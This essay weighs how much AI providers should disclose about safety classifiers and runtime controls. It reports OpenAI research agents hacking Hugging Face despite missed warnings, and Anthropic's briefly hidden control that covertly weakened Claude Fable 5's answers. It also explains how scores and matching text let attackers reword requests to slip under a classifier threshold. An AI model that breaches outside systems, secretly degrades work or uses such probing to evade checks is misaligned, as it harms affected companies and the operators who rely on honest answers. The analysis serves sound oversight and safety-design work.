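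A team had seen the agents' messages in May, and the June responders had noticed them too, but in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not know about the exchange or understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It does not say how many other alerts its staff handled in those weeks, so outsiders cannot judge how much these signals stood out.

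The account of who saw what comes mainly from OpenAI's own report. Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis of the incident, but according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. All four signals in the table fall outside those dates.

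OpenAI has since extended its chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a separate system examines a model's written reasoning and actions. Earlier monitoring focused more on staff's use of coding agents than on research runs like these. The company now aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of the monitor flagging a concern. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and if staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

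OpenAI believes that this system would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. It made that estimate knowing what to look for, and someone would still have had to stop the run after a page in July, which the responders had decided against in June. The rule about pausing addresses that decision by letting staff act without proof of harm. Other operators could adopt the same rule for their own agents, but the monitor would be harder to copy with a hosted model. Providers such as Anthropic block attempts to extract a model's raw reasoning, so operators would have to rely on the agent's actions and visible text.

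## How much does a visible control help an attacker?

Details that help an operator correct a wrong refusal can also help an attacker probe the control. Every decision a provider discloses gives the attacker feedback, and the more it reveals, the fewer attempts the attacker needs. This is the main argument for telling operators little, and Anthropic has made it about visible controls on its own models.

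Governments and companies made the same argument long before language models existed. *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2019) gives examples. The US tax authority hides the formula that helps it choose returns to audit, and the scores the formula produces, on the grounds that people who knew them could cheat undetected. Credit bureaus defend the secrecy of their scoring for much the same reason. The discussion site Reddit once published its code but held back the part that stopped automated accounts from manipulating votes.

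An attacker can get this feedback by opening an API account, without breaking into an operator's systems. Anyone with an account is an operator and receives the same response fields as the software company with the support assistant. A provider therefore has to assume that some attackers will read whatever it tells operators.

### What each level of visibility adds

Level 1, knowing that a control exists, helps an attacker very little, since anyone who asks a commercial model for malware already expects some kind of check.

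Level 2, the knowledge that a control fired on this request, often adds less than it seems to, because an attacker whose request fails can already see that no answer came. Knowing that a control fired rules out an outage or the model's own refusal, which saves some wasted attempts. It matters more after a fallback, because the attacker gets a fluent answer and might not otherwise notice that a control acted. Block-or-allow results alone can still help a determined attacker. In a simple simulation in *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021), about 30 accepted or rejected examples were enough to estimate a hidden rule closely. That rule depended on a single number, so it was far simpler than a classifier that reads text.

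Someone who has asked about one subject can usually guess the policy area (level 3). Learning it is more useful when a request mixes several subjects, because it shows which of them triggered the control.

A score (level 4) can move with every attempt and show the attacker whether the last change helped. A yes-or-no result stays the same until a request crosses the threshold, so the attacker learns little from most attempts. Microsoft's four severity labels reveal less than a precise number would, since many changes to a request leave the label the same.

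Level 5 can make probing unnecessary. An attacker who can read a list of banned words knows what to avoid, and one who can see the matching passage knows which part of the request to change. The biggest increase in risk therefore probably comes between levels 3 and 4. This ranking is inferred from how much each signal reveals and has not been measured.

### Why a known rule may need a stricter threshold

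Disclosure can also hurt honest users, because a provider may tighten a rule once attackers know it. Researchers call this problem strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) opens with an example from school admissions. The number of books in a family's home is a good predictor of a child's success at school, but parents who know that a school counts books can fill the attic with unread ones.

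They describe the problem as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule *f*, which gives +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. Contestant can then change an input *x* into another input, Δ(*x*), at a cost *c*. Jury wants its decision to match the correct label of the original input, while Contestant wants acceptance at a low price:

- Jury's payoff is the probability that *f*(Δ(*x*)) equals the correct label *h*(*x*).
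- Contestant's payoff is the average of *f*(Δ(*x*)) − *c*(*x*, Δ(*x*)).

Contestant gains 2 by going from −1 to +1, so it makes a change only if the penalty for that change is less than 2. Jury can anticipate this and move its threshold by the same amount.

Suppose a provider's classifier scores requests from 0 to 10 for signs of hacking and blocks scores of 8 or more. Attackers who know the rule can reword a request to lower its score by up to 2 and still get what they want. A request that would have scored 9 then scores 7 and passes. To catch every reworded request that would have scored 8 or more, the provider has to lower the threshold to 6. But it then also blocks a customer's harmless error log that scores 7.

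| Request | Threshold 8, nobody adapts | Threshold 8, attackers adapt | Threshold 6, attackers adapt | Threshold 6, everyone adapts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, true score 9 | Blocked | Allowed, scores 7 | Blocked, scores 7 | Blocked, scores 7 |
| Error log, true score 7 | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked | Allowed, scores 5 |

If another 300 of the software company's 100,000 harmless questions a month score between 6 and 8, the stricter threshold raises wrong refusals from 50 to 350.

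The last column is closest to the original game, in which everyone knows the rule and adapts to it. The extra false positives come from honest people who don't know the rule or can't act on it. If the software company knew that commit hashes raised the score, it could strip them from the logs, and the stricter threshold would do its customers little harm. Honest operators are worst off when only attackers have worked out the rule.

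Adapting takes effort, though. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) proves that the burden on people who deserve acceptance never falls as the threshold gets stricter. For the software company, that burden is the engineering time spent cleaning up logs that were already harmless.

A provider can limit the problem by relying on features that attackers can't easily change. Hardt and colleagues tested this on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. A spammer can easily make a message longer or shorter, but loses income by removing the link or phone number it was written to spread. A rule that accounted for what spammers lose by changing each feature beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming, and even when the researchers gave it the wrong values for those losses. They simulated the spammers' reactions and chose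 the losses by hand, so real spammers might behave differently.

The same idea favours checking a model's answers as well as the questions, because an attacker can easily rephrase a question but still needs the harmful instructions in the answer. Hardt and colleagues hoped that public rules of this kind could sometimes work as well as secret ones, but accepted that in other cases good performance might depend on secrecy.

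### Kerckhoffs's principle and its limits

Security engineers have long distrusted secrecy. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs advised that a military cipher system should be one the enemy could steal "without causing trouble". In the modern version of his principle, a cipher should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) applies this principle to AI. It mainly objects to secrecy as the chief protection, because that can give a false sense of security, and it doesn't call for disclosing every detail.

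*The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (2026) traces the case against secrecy more to economics and human behaviour than to computer science. Owners may neglect flaws that outsiders can't see, and software companies denied that bugs existed until researchers began to publish them routinely. Vendors also have commercial reasons to prefer secrecy. The same applies to safety classifiers, since a provider has less reason to correct false positives that operators can't identify.

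The technical side of the analogy is weaker. If a cipher's key leaks, its owner can choose a new one and keep the design. A classifier has no separate key, because its learned settings and threshold determine which texts pass. A good cipher also remains practically unbreakable when everyone knows its design, whereas a classifier regularly makes mistakes. Service A's classifier, in the earlier example, missed 50 of 1,000 harmful requests a month without any disclosure. Details of the rule could help attackers find more harmful requests that the classifier misses. The provider often can't simply fix these errors, because a change that catches more harmful requests may also block more legitimate ones.

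According to *Gaming security by obscurity* (2011), Kerckhoffs's principle requires a system to survive "unhindered probing". AI providers do hinder probing. OpenAI, for instance, tracks risky requests and can suspend the account that sends them. A classifier on such a service therefore has less to withstand than a stolen cipher machine, which the enemy can examine for as long as they like.

Secrecy also works better against some attackers than others. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* argues that it can help against a first attack, or when attackers don't learn from earlier attempts or from each other. That describes someone who tries one harmful request and gives up, but not someone who probes an API to learn from failures. For machine learning in general, *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) similarly concludes that hiding a defence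 makes an attack harder, but that a motivated attacker can still get around it.

A more modest version of the principle may suit classifiers better. *Increased security through open source* (2008) points out that a system's design and implementation were nearly the same in Kerckhoffs's day and are now very different. A provider could publish a control's design, including which harms it screens for and what happens after a flag, and keep the trained classifier and its thresholds private. Operators would then know what kind of control was in place, but attackers would still have to find its weak points themselves.

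### When secrecy hurts the institution

Secrecy can also make a classifier less accurate. Ghalme and colleagues studied the game between Jury and Contestant with Jury's rule hidden from Contestant. Loan applicants, for example, have to guess the lender's rule from what happened to people they know. The lender has made its rule strict because it expects applicants to adapt. Some of them adapt in the wrong way or not enough, so the lender rejects people it should have accepted.

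Ghalme and colleagues call the resulting loss the price of opacity, defined as the lender's error rate when applicants respond to their guess at the rule, minus its error rate when they respond to the real rule. If this difference is positive, the lender would make fewer mistakes by publishing the rule. They prove that it is always positive if the share of people whose outcome changes because of wrong guesses is more than twice the error rate of the published rule.

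Suppose a published rule misjudges 4% of applicants, and hiding it changes the outcome for 10%. In the model, the rule accepts all of that 10% when it is published and rejects them when it is hidden. The published rule wrongly accepted at most 4% of applicants, so hiding it wrongly rejects at least 6%. Even if secrecy corrects all the old mistakes, the error rate rises from 4% to 6%.

In the simulation that described each applicant by a single number, hiding the rule raised the error rate by about 50 percentage points when applicants had seen very few examples. The increase levelled off at about 30 points once they had seen around 100, although their guesses were already very close to the real rule. Small errors in those guesses mattered so much because people who adapt usually stop just past the line, where a slight misjudgement leaves them on the wrong side.

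The team also used 20,222 loan records from Prosper, a lending platform, and simulated how applicants would change details such as the amount they asked for. Keeping the rule secret raised the lender's error rate by about 9 points when applicants were poorly informed and by about 4 points when they had seen 4,096 examples. When applicants had very little information, the lender rejected roughly half of the qualified applicants it would have accepted under a public rule. One simulated applicant would have got the loan if she had changed nothing, but nearly all her contacts had been refused, so she altered her application and was rejected.

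An operator with no information about a provider's classifier is in a similar position. The software company might respond to unexplained refusals by removing version numbers from the logs, which would make the assistant's answers worse, while leaving in the commit hashes that caused the refusals.

But the result does not settle the question for dangerous requests. The price of opacity can be negative, meaning that secrecy sometimes reduces errors. The model also gives every mistake equal weight, whereas a provider may reasonably accept hundreds of wrong refusals to stop one person from getting help with a biological weapon. And most end users never adapt to a safety classifier, so the lender's mistake of setting a rule too strict for people who guess badly may be less common in this setting.

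Later theoretical work supports the general point without recommending full disclosure. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025), people respond to an average of the decision-maker's past rules, and hiding the current rule raises the upper bound on the decision-maker's mistakes. In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026), Hikri and Rosenfeld let the institution choose its classifier together with the information it publishes. They argue that transparency can help, though complete transparency isn't always best.

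Before disclosing a control, a provider could also try to estimate how much less effective disclosure would make it. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) compares how well the best secret rule would perform if nobody manipulated it with how well the best public rule would perform after people adapted to it. The difference is the most effectiveness that transparency could take away, because people may manipulate the secret rule too. The estimate requires knowing how hard it is for people to change their behaviour, which is difficult to learn about attackers because they don't volunteer for experiments. Testing disclosure on a small group first is also risky because the rule could leak to everyone else.

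### When people can game a rule

Cofone and Strandburg argue that institutions warn of gaming far more often than the risk is plausible. Strandburg told NYU Law's *Inner Workings* that the argument sometimes seemed to be an excuse for avoiding a debate about trade secrets. They argue that disclosure leads to harmful gaming only if the rule relies on a loose proxy, a feature only weakly tied to what the institution wants to know. People must also be able to change that feature and find the change worthwhile, and the change must lead to a wrong decision.

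Many rules fail at least one of these conditions. A short applicant for a shelf-stacking job can't become taller after learning that the employer considers height. Someone who starts paying debts on time after learning how credit scores work has probably become a better borrower. A drug smuggler could stop buying last-minute plane tickets with cash, but may need to buy them that way to stay in business.

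Safety classifiers meet these conditions more easily than most of the systems Cofone and Strandburg discuss. Wording is a loose proxy for intent, and people can change it in seconds. Lenders and courts can often get their data from third parties, but a safety classifier reads text that the attacker wrote. Cofone and Strandburg also expect complexity to protect many algorithms, because a person would have to change several features in a coordinated way. Complexity protects an API less than it protects a lender from someone who applies for one loan a year, because an attacker can try the API again at once and doesn't need to understand why an attempt worked.

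Their distinction between gaming and correcting an error still applies. If the software company strips commit hashes from error logs, it makes the classifier more accurate by removing a misleading feature from harmless requests, whereas an attacker who disguises a request for malware makes it less accurate. The same disclosure can lead to either response, so a provider has to ask which is more likely and how much harm each would do.

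Cofone and Strandburg would also disclose some kinds of information more readily than others. An institution can usually reveal what its algorithm tries to predict (for a safety classifier, the policy area), since people can't change that choice. Confirming that a classifier considers something obvious also reveals little. An attacker probably already knows that a request for malware may count as hacking, and would learn much more from how heavily the classifier weighs each part of the request.

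### What explanations did on Reddit

Evidence on how people respond to explanations comes mostly from content moderation. In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019) studied what Reddit users did after moderators removed their posts, with or without an explanation. Using a sample of 32 million posts, they sorted the explanations by topic with software that groups texts by shared words. They then linked the explanations to each user's later posts and removals.

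Many of the explanations for removals taught users about a community's norms, and users who received an explanation were less likely to have later posts removed. *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit* (2025) cites such evidence to argue for more transparent moderation. A companion study, *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, 2019), also found that users who received explanations were more likely to consider the removal fair and to post again.

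The large study was observational, because the researchers did not randomly assign explanations to users. Communities that explain their removals may also have clearer rules or more patient moderators, and moderators may make more effort with users who seem willing to learn. Statistical adjustments can account for differences that appear in the data, but not for a moderator's unrecorded impression that someone meant well.

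A user may have fewer posts removed after learning to follow the rules or after learning to avoid detection, and a count of removals doesn't show which happened. Most people who break a forum's rules are probably careless or new, so the first explanation is more likely. Still, a small group could learn to avoid detection and barely change an average over millions of posts. That average is a reasonable guide when the concern is insults, but the small group matters most when the concern is help with weapons.

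Explanations can reach people besides the rule-breaker. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (2023) examined 85.5 million posts by 5.9 million users in two Reddit communities and found significant effects on people who had only seen explanations given to others. Operators also share advice on forums, so an explanation sent to one can help many others fix their products, but attackers can read the same forums. The effects may also depend on how moderators explain a removal. *Who, Why, and How*, an analysis of almost 11.8 million Reddit moderation events from 2021 to 2025, reports that users' later behaviour varied with who moderated them, which kind of rule they broke and how the message was worded.

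### Which disclosures matter most

Precise scores, thresholds and matching text probably help an attacker most, because they show which changes bring a request closer to passing. Honest operators have less use for scores and thresholds when only the provider can adjust the threshold. Matching text is a harder case, because it would have led the software company straight to the commit hashes but could be just as useful to someone trying to disguise a request.

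Honest operators benefit more than attackers from seeing the request's identifier, the time, the action taken and the name of the model that answered. An attacker already knows which request they sent and when, and can usually see whether an answer came. They learn more from these details after a fallback to another model, but an attacker who wanted harmful instructions can often judge from the answer whether they got them.

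The policy area falls in between, but the case for disclosing it is fairly strong. An attacker learns little from it about how to pass, and it helps an operator find the cause of repeated refusals. The case for disclosing general advice about frequent false positives is similar. Anthropic's public warning about commit hashes gives attackers a small hint, but it is enough for the software company to start cleaning its logs.

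## Should a provider ever hide a control from the operator?

In June 2026 Anthropic launched a control that would have acted without notifying operators. Anthropic abandoned the secrecy within about two days, after an outcry, but critics and defenders had by then raised most of the arguments for and against hidden controls.

### The control on page 13

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June with a 319-page system card, a document that describes a model's tests and safety measures. Page 13 of the card discloses a control on requests about developing frontier language models, the most capable kind. The card's examples are pipelines for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), systems for training across many machines, and machine learning chip design.

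Fable 5's controls on cybersecurity and biology openly handed flagged requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Under the new control, Fable 5 would still answer, but less helpfully. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original wording, which said the control's effects would "not be visible to the user". In the Codex case, users could discover the switch because the older model's name appeared in the logs. With the new control, the logs would presumably have shown nothing odd, since Fable 5 wrote the answer itself.

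Anthropic named three methods as examples, including prompt modification. If an engineer asks how to split a training run across 500 chips, the provider might add an instruction to the prompt that the engineer never sees, telling the model to keep its answer general.

A steering vector is added to a model's activations while it runs. One common way to make one is to record the activations while the model writes vague answers and detailed ones, average each set, and subtract the detailed average from the vague one. Adding this vector during the engineer's request pushes the answer towards vagueness without changing the question.

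Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or a small set of added ones, and leaves the rest unchanged. A provider could use it to train an add-on that makes the model worse at one subject, and activate the add-on only for flagged requests.

Changing a model while it runs can cause more damage than intended. In the revised system card, Anthropic reports that early prototypes of the control caused repeated reasoning failures in Claude Mythos 5, the version of the model with fewer restrictions. It raised this as a welfare concern but found no increase in the model's apparent distress with the version of the control it launched. An operator's engineer who saw such failures without knowing about the control would probably look for a mistake in the operator's own prompt.

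### What 0.03% of traffic means

Anthropic estimated that the control would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Suppose these organisations are exactly 0.1% of customers, send as much traffic as the average customer and account for all the affected requests. They then send 0.1% of all traffic, and the control weakens the responses to 30% of their requests (0.03 ÷ 0.1).

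The result depends heavily on the assumption of average traffic, and companies that build AI models probably send far more than that.

| Traffic per affected organisation | Their share of all traffic | Share of their requests affected |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.1% | 30% |
| 10 times the average | 1% | 3% |
| 100 times the average | 10% | 0.3% |

Even 0.3% of requests matters. A developer who sends 200 requests in a day would have about a 45% chance of getting at least one weakened answer if the control acted on each request independently. In practice the weakened answers would cluster, so someone writing training code might get a dozen while a colleague working on the website got none.

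Outsiders could not check the estimate, because the control left no signal to count. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes many confident claims on Twitter that the real rate must have been much higher, but the people making those claims had no way of counting either.

### Two days in June

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the criticism began within hours of the release, and that some of it came from safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, called the policy "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, called it "secret sabotage" and wrote that it strengthened the argument that companies use AI safety as an excuse for monopolistic behaviour.

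Late on 10 June, Anthropic announced that it would make the control visible, as Understanding AI reported. "We made the wrong tradeoff," the company wrote in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*. The company added that users should be able to see which controls are in place and why.

The next day, Anthropic published a revised system card. The restriction remained, but section 1.5 now describes a classifier with the same notices, refusal categories and fallbacks as the ones for cybersecurity and biology. The changelog records that an earlier version of the control existed and lists the passages that Anthropic changed.

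### The case for hiding it

Anthropic argued in its statement that people can probe a visible control, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden control can have a narrower target, which would let the company launch quickly with very few false positives.

*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* explains that a visible downgrade makes probing easy, so the provider has to compensate by flagging a wider range of requests, including some that are plainly harmless. In the earlier threshold example, if attackers never learned that the control had caught them, they would not adapt, and the software company would avoid 300 wrong refusals a month.

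Secrecy may also work better against the people Anthropic was worried about. According to the same post, the company later said these were mainly foreign adversaries, whom terms of service and account bans hardly deter. A laboratory that gets a refusal can rephrase the request or open another account, but if it gets a mediocre answer, it may conclude that the model is poor at chip design and give up. Almost all other customers get the new model sooner and with fewer interruptions. The post's author, who strongly opposed the hidden control, conceded that it was the most user-friendly option judged only by the answers people received.

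Some of this is doubtful. Once Anthropic had announced the control, the secrecy may have worked worst against the well-funded laboratories it was meant for. Such a laboratory can measure whether training code runs fast and compare Fable 5's suggestions with those of another model or its own engineers, which a small university group often can't do.

The argument about speed also looks weaker in hindsight, because Anthropic began replacing the hidden control with a visible one within days. The main drawback was lower precision. Goldman quotes Anthropic's warning that users might see more false positives, and in the revised card Anthropic explains that it prioritized robustness and coverage to launch sooner. Lambert suggested another option in *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*: "Don't release the model if you can't hit your safety targets." A delay would have cost Anthropic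 revenue and kept the model from everyone else, but it would not have misled anyone.

### What a hidden change costs honest users

One of Anthropic's own tests shows why researchers need the signal. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 programming tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%, although both run on the same underlying model. Anthropic had a likely explanation, because in 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts a visible control had stopped the model and Opus 4.8 had finished the task. If the control had been hidden, an outside team would have seen the lower score without that explanation and might have reported that Fable 5 was worse at programming. According to Understanding AI, critics of the policy worried about this kind of academic testing.

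A hidden control also prevents people from contesting its mistakes. Suppose the software company trains a small model to sort support tickets and asks Fable 5 why the training is slow. If a visible control misclassifies this as frontier development, it interrupts the work, and the company can report the refusal. If a hidden control makes the same mistake, the company may follow Fable 5's poor advice, rent twice as many chips as it needs and never learn why. Anthropic claims few false positives, but the comparison also depends on the harm from each one, and a hidden mistake can do more harm than a visible one.

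A hidden control also gives operators reason to doubt answers it did not affect. Suppose Fable 5 gives a poor answer to 10% of questions without the control, and the control makes every answer it affects a poor one. For an organisation with 0.03% of its requests affected, which is the average rate, about one poor answer in 330 would come from the control. For one with 3% affected, it would be nearly one in four. Neither organisation can tell which answers these are, so both have to accept the uncertainty or check far more answers than the control changed.

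*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* treats this doubt as the decisive objection to a hidden control. If the control affects 0.03% of requests but people worry about 3% of them, the worry does more damage than the control. The post favours a visible control, even one that acts ten times as often in ten times as many organisations, because at worst those users get an answer from Opus 4.8. That judgement depends on how much people worry. Nobody measured this, but the reaction in June suggests that many people did worry.

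Hiding a control can also reduce safety. In the system card, Anthropic considers the risk that its model might undermine research at other AI developers. It thinks operators would notice, partly because the model would probably reveal itself through "clumsy or inexplicable actions". Operators who know that the provider sometimes weakens answers on purpose may attribute such actions to the provider and ignore behaviour that should alarm them. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert went further and called a model that becomes less intelligent without telling him "categorically misaligned".

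Training changes a model for all its users, so an operator that tests the model also tests the effects of that training. A hidden runtime control can weaken the response to one request but not to a similar one, and the operator's tests may never trigger it. This difference counts against defending hidden controls on the grounds that every AI company already suppresses some answers through training, in ways that users can't see.

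### Objections to the restriction itself

Many critics objected to the secrecy and the restriction together, but making the control visible dealt with only some of their complaints.

| Critic | Objection | Did visibility answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nathan Lambert | The model gets weaker without notice | Yes, though he thinks the loss of trust will last |
| Academic testers | Hidden changes distort results | Mostly, since they can set flagged requests aside but still can't test Fable 5 on them |
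| Simon Willison, a software developer | Anthropic should drop this category of refusals entirely | No |
| Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group Fast.ai | Anthropic keeps its best model for its own frontier research, which increases its power | No |
| Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher | Limits on AI research slow down science, including work on cancer | No |

In the system card, Anthropic says the restriction is meant to avoid speeding up other developers who build equally risky models without comparable protections, though it is unsure how severe that danger is. It also notes that its terms already forbid customers to use Claude to build competing models. In *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that Anthropic added national security as a reason after the reversal. The United States and its allies lead in advanced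 chips and the software that runs them, and Anthropic does not want Claude to help adversaries catch up.

People can reject all these reasons and still prefer a visible restriction to a hidden one. Suppliers often limit what customers may do with their products, and a customer who dislikes the limits can go elsewhere. That option is much less useful if the customer can't tell when a limit applies.

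The possible commercial motive is hard to separate from the secrecy. Lambert described the hidden control as "market entrenchment" and asked why AI research had no visible classifier when the other areas did. Earlier that month, Anthropic had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. None of this proves that Anthropic acted for commercial reasons, and *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* allows that its motives may have mixed safety and competition, and considers both legitimate.

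But the provider's motive affects how much an outsider should take on trust. A provider gains little when its classifier mistakes a harmless error log for hacking, but it may benefit from weakening a competitor's answers by mistake. The stated reasons also cover different people. The argument about chips applies to a designer in a rival country, while the ban on competing models applies just as much to a start-up in Texas. If refusals are visible, customers can compare them to see whom the control stops, but if the control is hidden, they have to trust a company that may gain from its errors.

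### Was secrecy needed to avoid false positives?

By September 2026, the visible control had been running for about three months. Anthropic's documentation now lists its category, `frontier_llm`, among three with "low volumes of false positives". If that is right, Anthropic did not need secrecy for long to keep false positives low.

The evidence is weak, though. Anthropic measured the false positives itself, and even a small number of them can be a large share of the refusals. Anthropic originally estimated that the control would stop 300 requests in a million. At that rate, 100 mistakes per million requests would make a third of the refusals wrong. Anthropic also warns in the same documentation that harmless machine-learning work can trigger the control.

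The answer also depends on who decides what counts as a false positive. A university group that trains a medium-sized model to study how training works may consider the refusal of its request a false positive, while Anthropic may consider it correct. A count of false positives also doesn't show how many requests from real competitors got through. Anthropic may have reduced false positives by making the classifier more lenient, in which case visibility still had a drawback, because more of those requests could get through.

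Cybersecurity gives Anthropic's original argument more support. Cybersecurity and biology both had visible controls from the start, but Anthropic includes biology and not cybersecurity among the categories with few false positives. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, Anthropic reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but still expects the cybersecurity classifiers to block some harmless work. It chose a wider safety margin because the new model is better at hacking. Visible controls can evidently become fairly precise within months in some areas, but take longer in others.

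No comparable figures exist for the hidden version, which lasted only a few days. The claim that it would have made fewer mistakes is plausible but untested.

### Would a general announcement be enough?

A provider might compromise by disclosing that a hidden control exists and what it covers, without revealing each use. Attackers would then get no feedback on individual requests, and honest customers could decide whether to accept the risk. Operators would be at level 1 of the five levels of visibility.

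Anthropic had in effect tried this already by describing the hidden control in a public document, naming the affected subjects and methods, and estimating the share of traffic affected. This was far better than saying nothing, because otherwise the public might never have found out and could not have objected. But the notice was on page 13 of a very long document, so many affected operators were unlikely to read it. A prominent notice in the API documentation would have solved this.

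A general warning would not have removed the doubt, and might have made it worse by reaching more people. It tells everyone who works near the subject that any answer might be deliberately poor, but not which ones are. A signal on each affected request confines the doubt to those requests. A tax authority that hides its formula for choosing audits is more acceptable, because a taxpayer it audits learns of the audit and can respond.

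A provider can keep its rules secret and still disclose that it acted. It can also monitor for suspicious patterns without telling the operator each time, provided the answers stay the same, because this doesn't corrupt anyone's work. The operator has a much stronger claim to be told when the provider refuses a request, reroutes it or weakens the answer.

Hiding a control would be easiest to justify on subjects where a single useful answer could contribute to mass deaths. Someone who wants a biological weapon and sees a refusal knows to keep trying, while a subtly wrong answer might waste months of their time. But a hospital laboratory could receive the same wrong answer by mistake and act on it. Anthropic used visible controls for biology and cybersecurity from the first day, and hid only the one covering work on competing models.

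## How can an operator be told without telling an attacker?

Some operators are attackers, since anyone can open an API account. Honest operators can also pass details on to attackers. The software company's application might display the provider's whole response on the customer's screen, or a support agent might read the policy area aloud to a caller who claims to be confused. A company that resells access may never meet the people who use it.

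Looking for suspicious accounts one at a time doesn't solve this. According to Anthropic, people who distill a model without permission, which means training another model on its output to copy its abilities, often use thousands of fake accounts. Each account may send too few requests to stand out, while together they collect everything the responses disclose.

An ordinary response should therefore contain only what the provider would show a stranger. To disclose more, the provider can delay the details, combine many requests in one report, or check who is asking.

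### Categories and published advice

When a refusal fits a policy area, Anthropic names the area but gives no score, so an attacker can't see whether each change to a request helped.

Broad labels also give honest operators less information. The category `general_harms` covers every part of the usage policy outside the four other areas, so two unrelated refusals can have the same label. An operator with 50 `general_harms` refusals has to read the messages to find out whether they share a cause.

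Published advice can partly make up for this. For refusals in the category `reasoning_extraction`, Anthropic suggests what to request instead, such as a short explanation of the answer or the evidence behind it. An operator who follows the advice gets a working product without learning anything about the threshold. Attackers can read the advice too, but it leads them to a request that Anthropic already allows.

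Advising operators on how to word a request works only if there is an acceptable way to do the same job. In biology, a vaccine laboratory and someone planning an attack may need the same answer, in which case advice on wording can't separate them.

### A reference number for the end user

An operator can show its customers less than it receives. When a control stops the question about the failed update, the support assistant could say that an automated safety check prevented an answer, offer a human agent and give a reference number. The agent could then look up the number in the operator's own system and find the event record, which includes the time, the policy area and the provider's request ID.

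Each refusal's number should be random. If the number for every cybersecurity refusal started with "C", customers could tell the category. The company's server should also remove the provider's fields before it sends anything to the customer's browser, because people can inspect data that the page doesn't display.

The company can also report a mistaken block using the provider's request ID, which lets the provider find the request without the company emailing a customer's log. OpenAI warns verified security customers not to include private keys or others' confidential data in such reports unless it specifically asks for them.

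This design keeps details from an attacker who is a customer, but not from one who is the operator. It can also fail at the support desk, where agents need a rule about what they may tell callers and time to read the message before they help. In this case, the agent can see that the log is harmless and answer the question personally.

### Firewalls and card payments

Websites have used reference numbers like this for years. A web application firewall blocks requests to a website that look like attacks. Cloudflare, which runs such firewalls for other companies, shows a blocked visitor a short notice with a reference called a Ray ID. The visitor can send it to the site's owner, who can find the request in the firewall's log and see which rule blocked it. If the rule is blocking honest customers, the owner can make an exception.

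Site owners can safely see a firewall's rules because it protects their own site, so they have little reason to help an attacker. A provider's safety classifier mostly protects other people, and the operator may be the person it is meant to stop. Attackers can still learn some of a firewall's rules by putting their own test site behind the same product and reading its log. But a site owner can also repair the weakness that an attack exploits, while a provider can't easily remove dangerous knowledge from a model.

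Card payments are closer to the AI case, because the merchant may be honest while the shopper is not. When a bank declines a payment, the merchant receives a code. Stripe, a payments company, has separate codes for insufficient funds, lost cards and stolen cards, among others. It advises merchants to show shoppers only a general decline message if the card is lost or stolen or the payment looks fraudulent. A thief then doesn't learn that the owner has reported the card.

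Merchants don't always learn why a card was declined, since banks often send them a general code. If the cardholder calls and proves who they are, the bank can tell them more than it told the merchant. AI providers could likewise decide how much to tell an operator based on what they know about that operator, since having an API account proves very little about who someone is.

### Delayed and aggregated reports

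Delaying details makes them less useful for probing. If an attacker got a score one second after each attempt, 1,000 attempts in a row would take about 17 minutes. If scores came once a week, the same sequence would take about 19 years. But the attacker could send 1,000 variants at once and wait for the report, so the report would also have to combine many requests to prevent anyone from matching a result to a variant.

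In a monthly report, the provider might tell the software company that its classifier refused 50 of the company's requests in the cybersecurity category, and that most of them contained long encoded strings. This would be enough for the company to identify the commit hashes as the cause. But an attacker who controls all the traffic on an account can fill it with variants of a single request, so that the average describes that request. Requiring a minimum number of requests for each report won't prevent this. Combining the traffic of many unrelated operators is safer, although the software company's problem may then be too small a part of the total to notice.

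The figures that companies publish today are usually much broader. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), states that safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests. These figures help the public judge the scale of enforcement, but an operator can't use them to explain 50 refusals.

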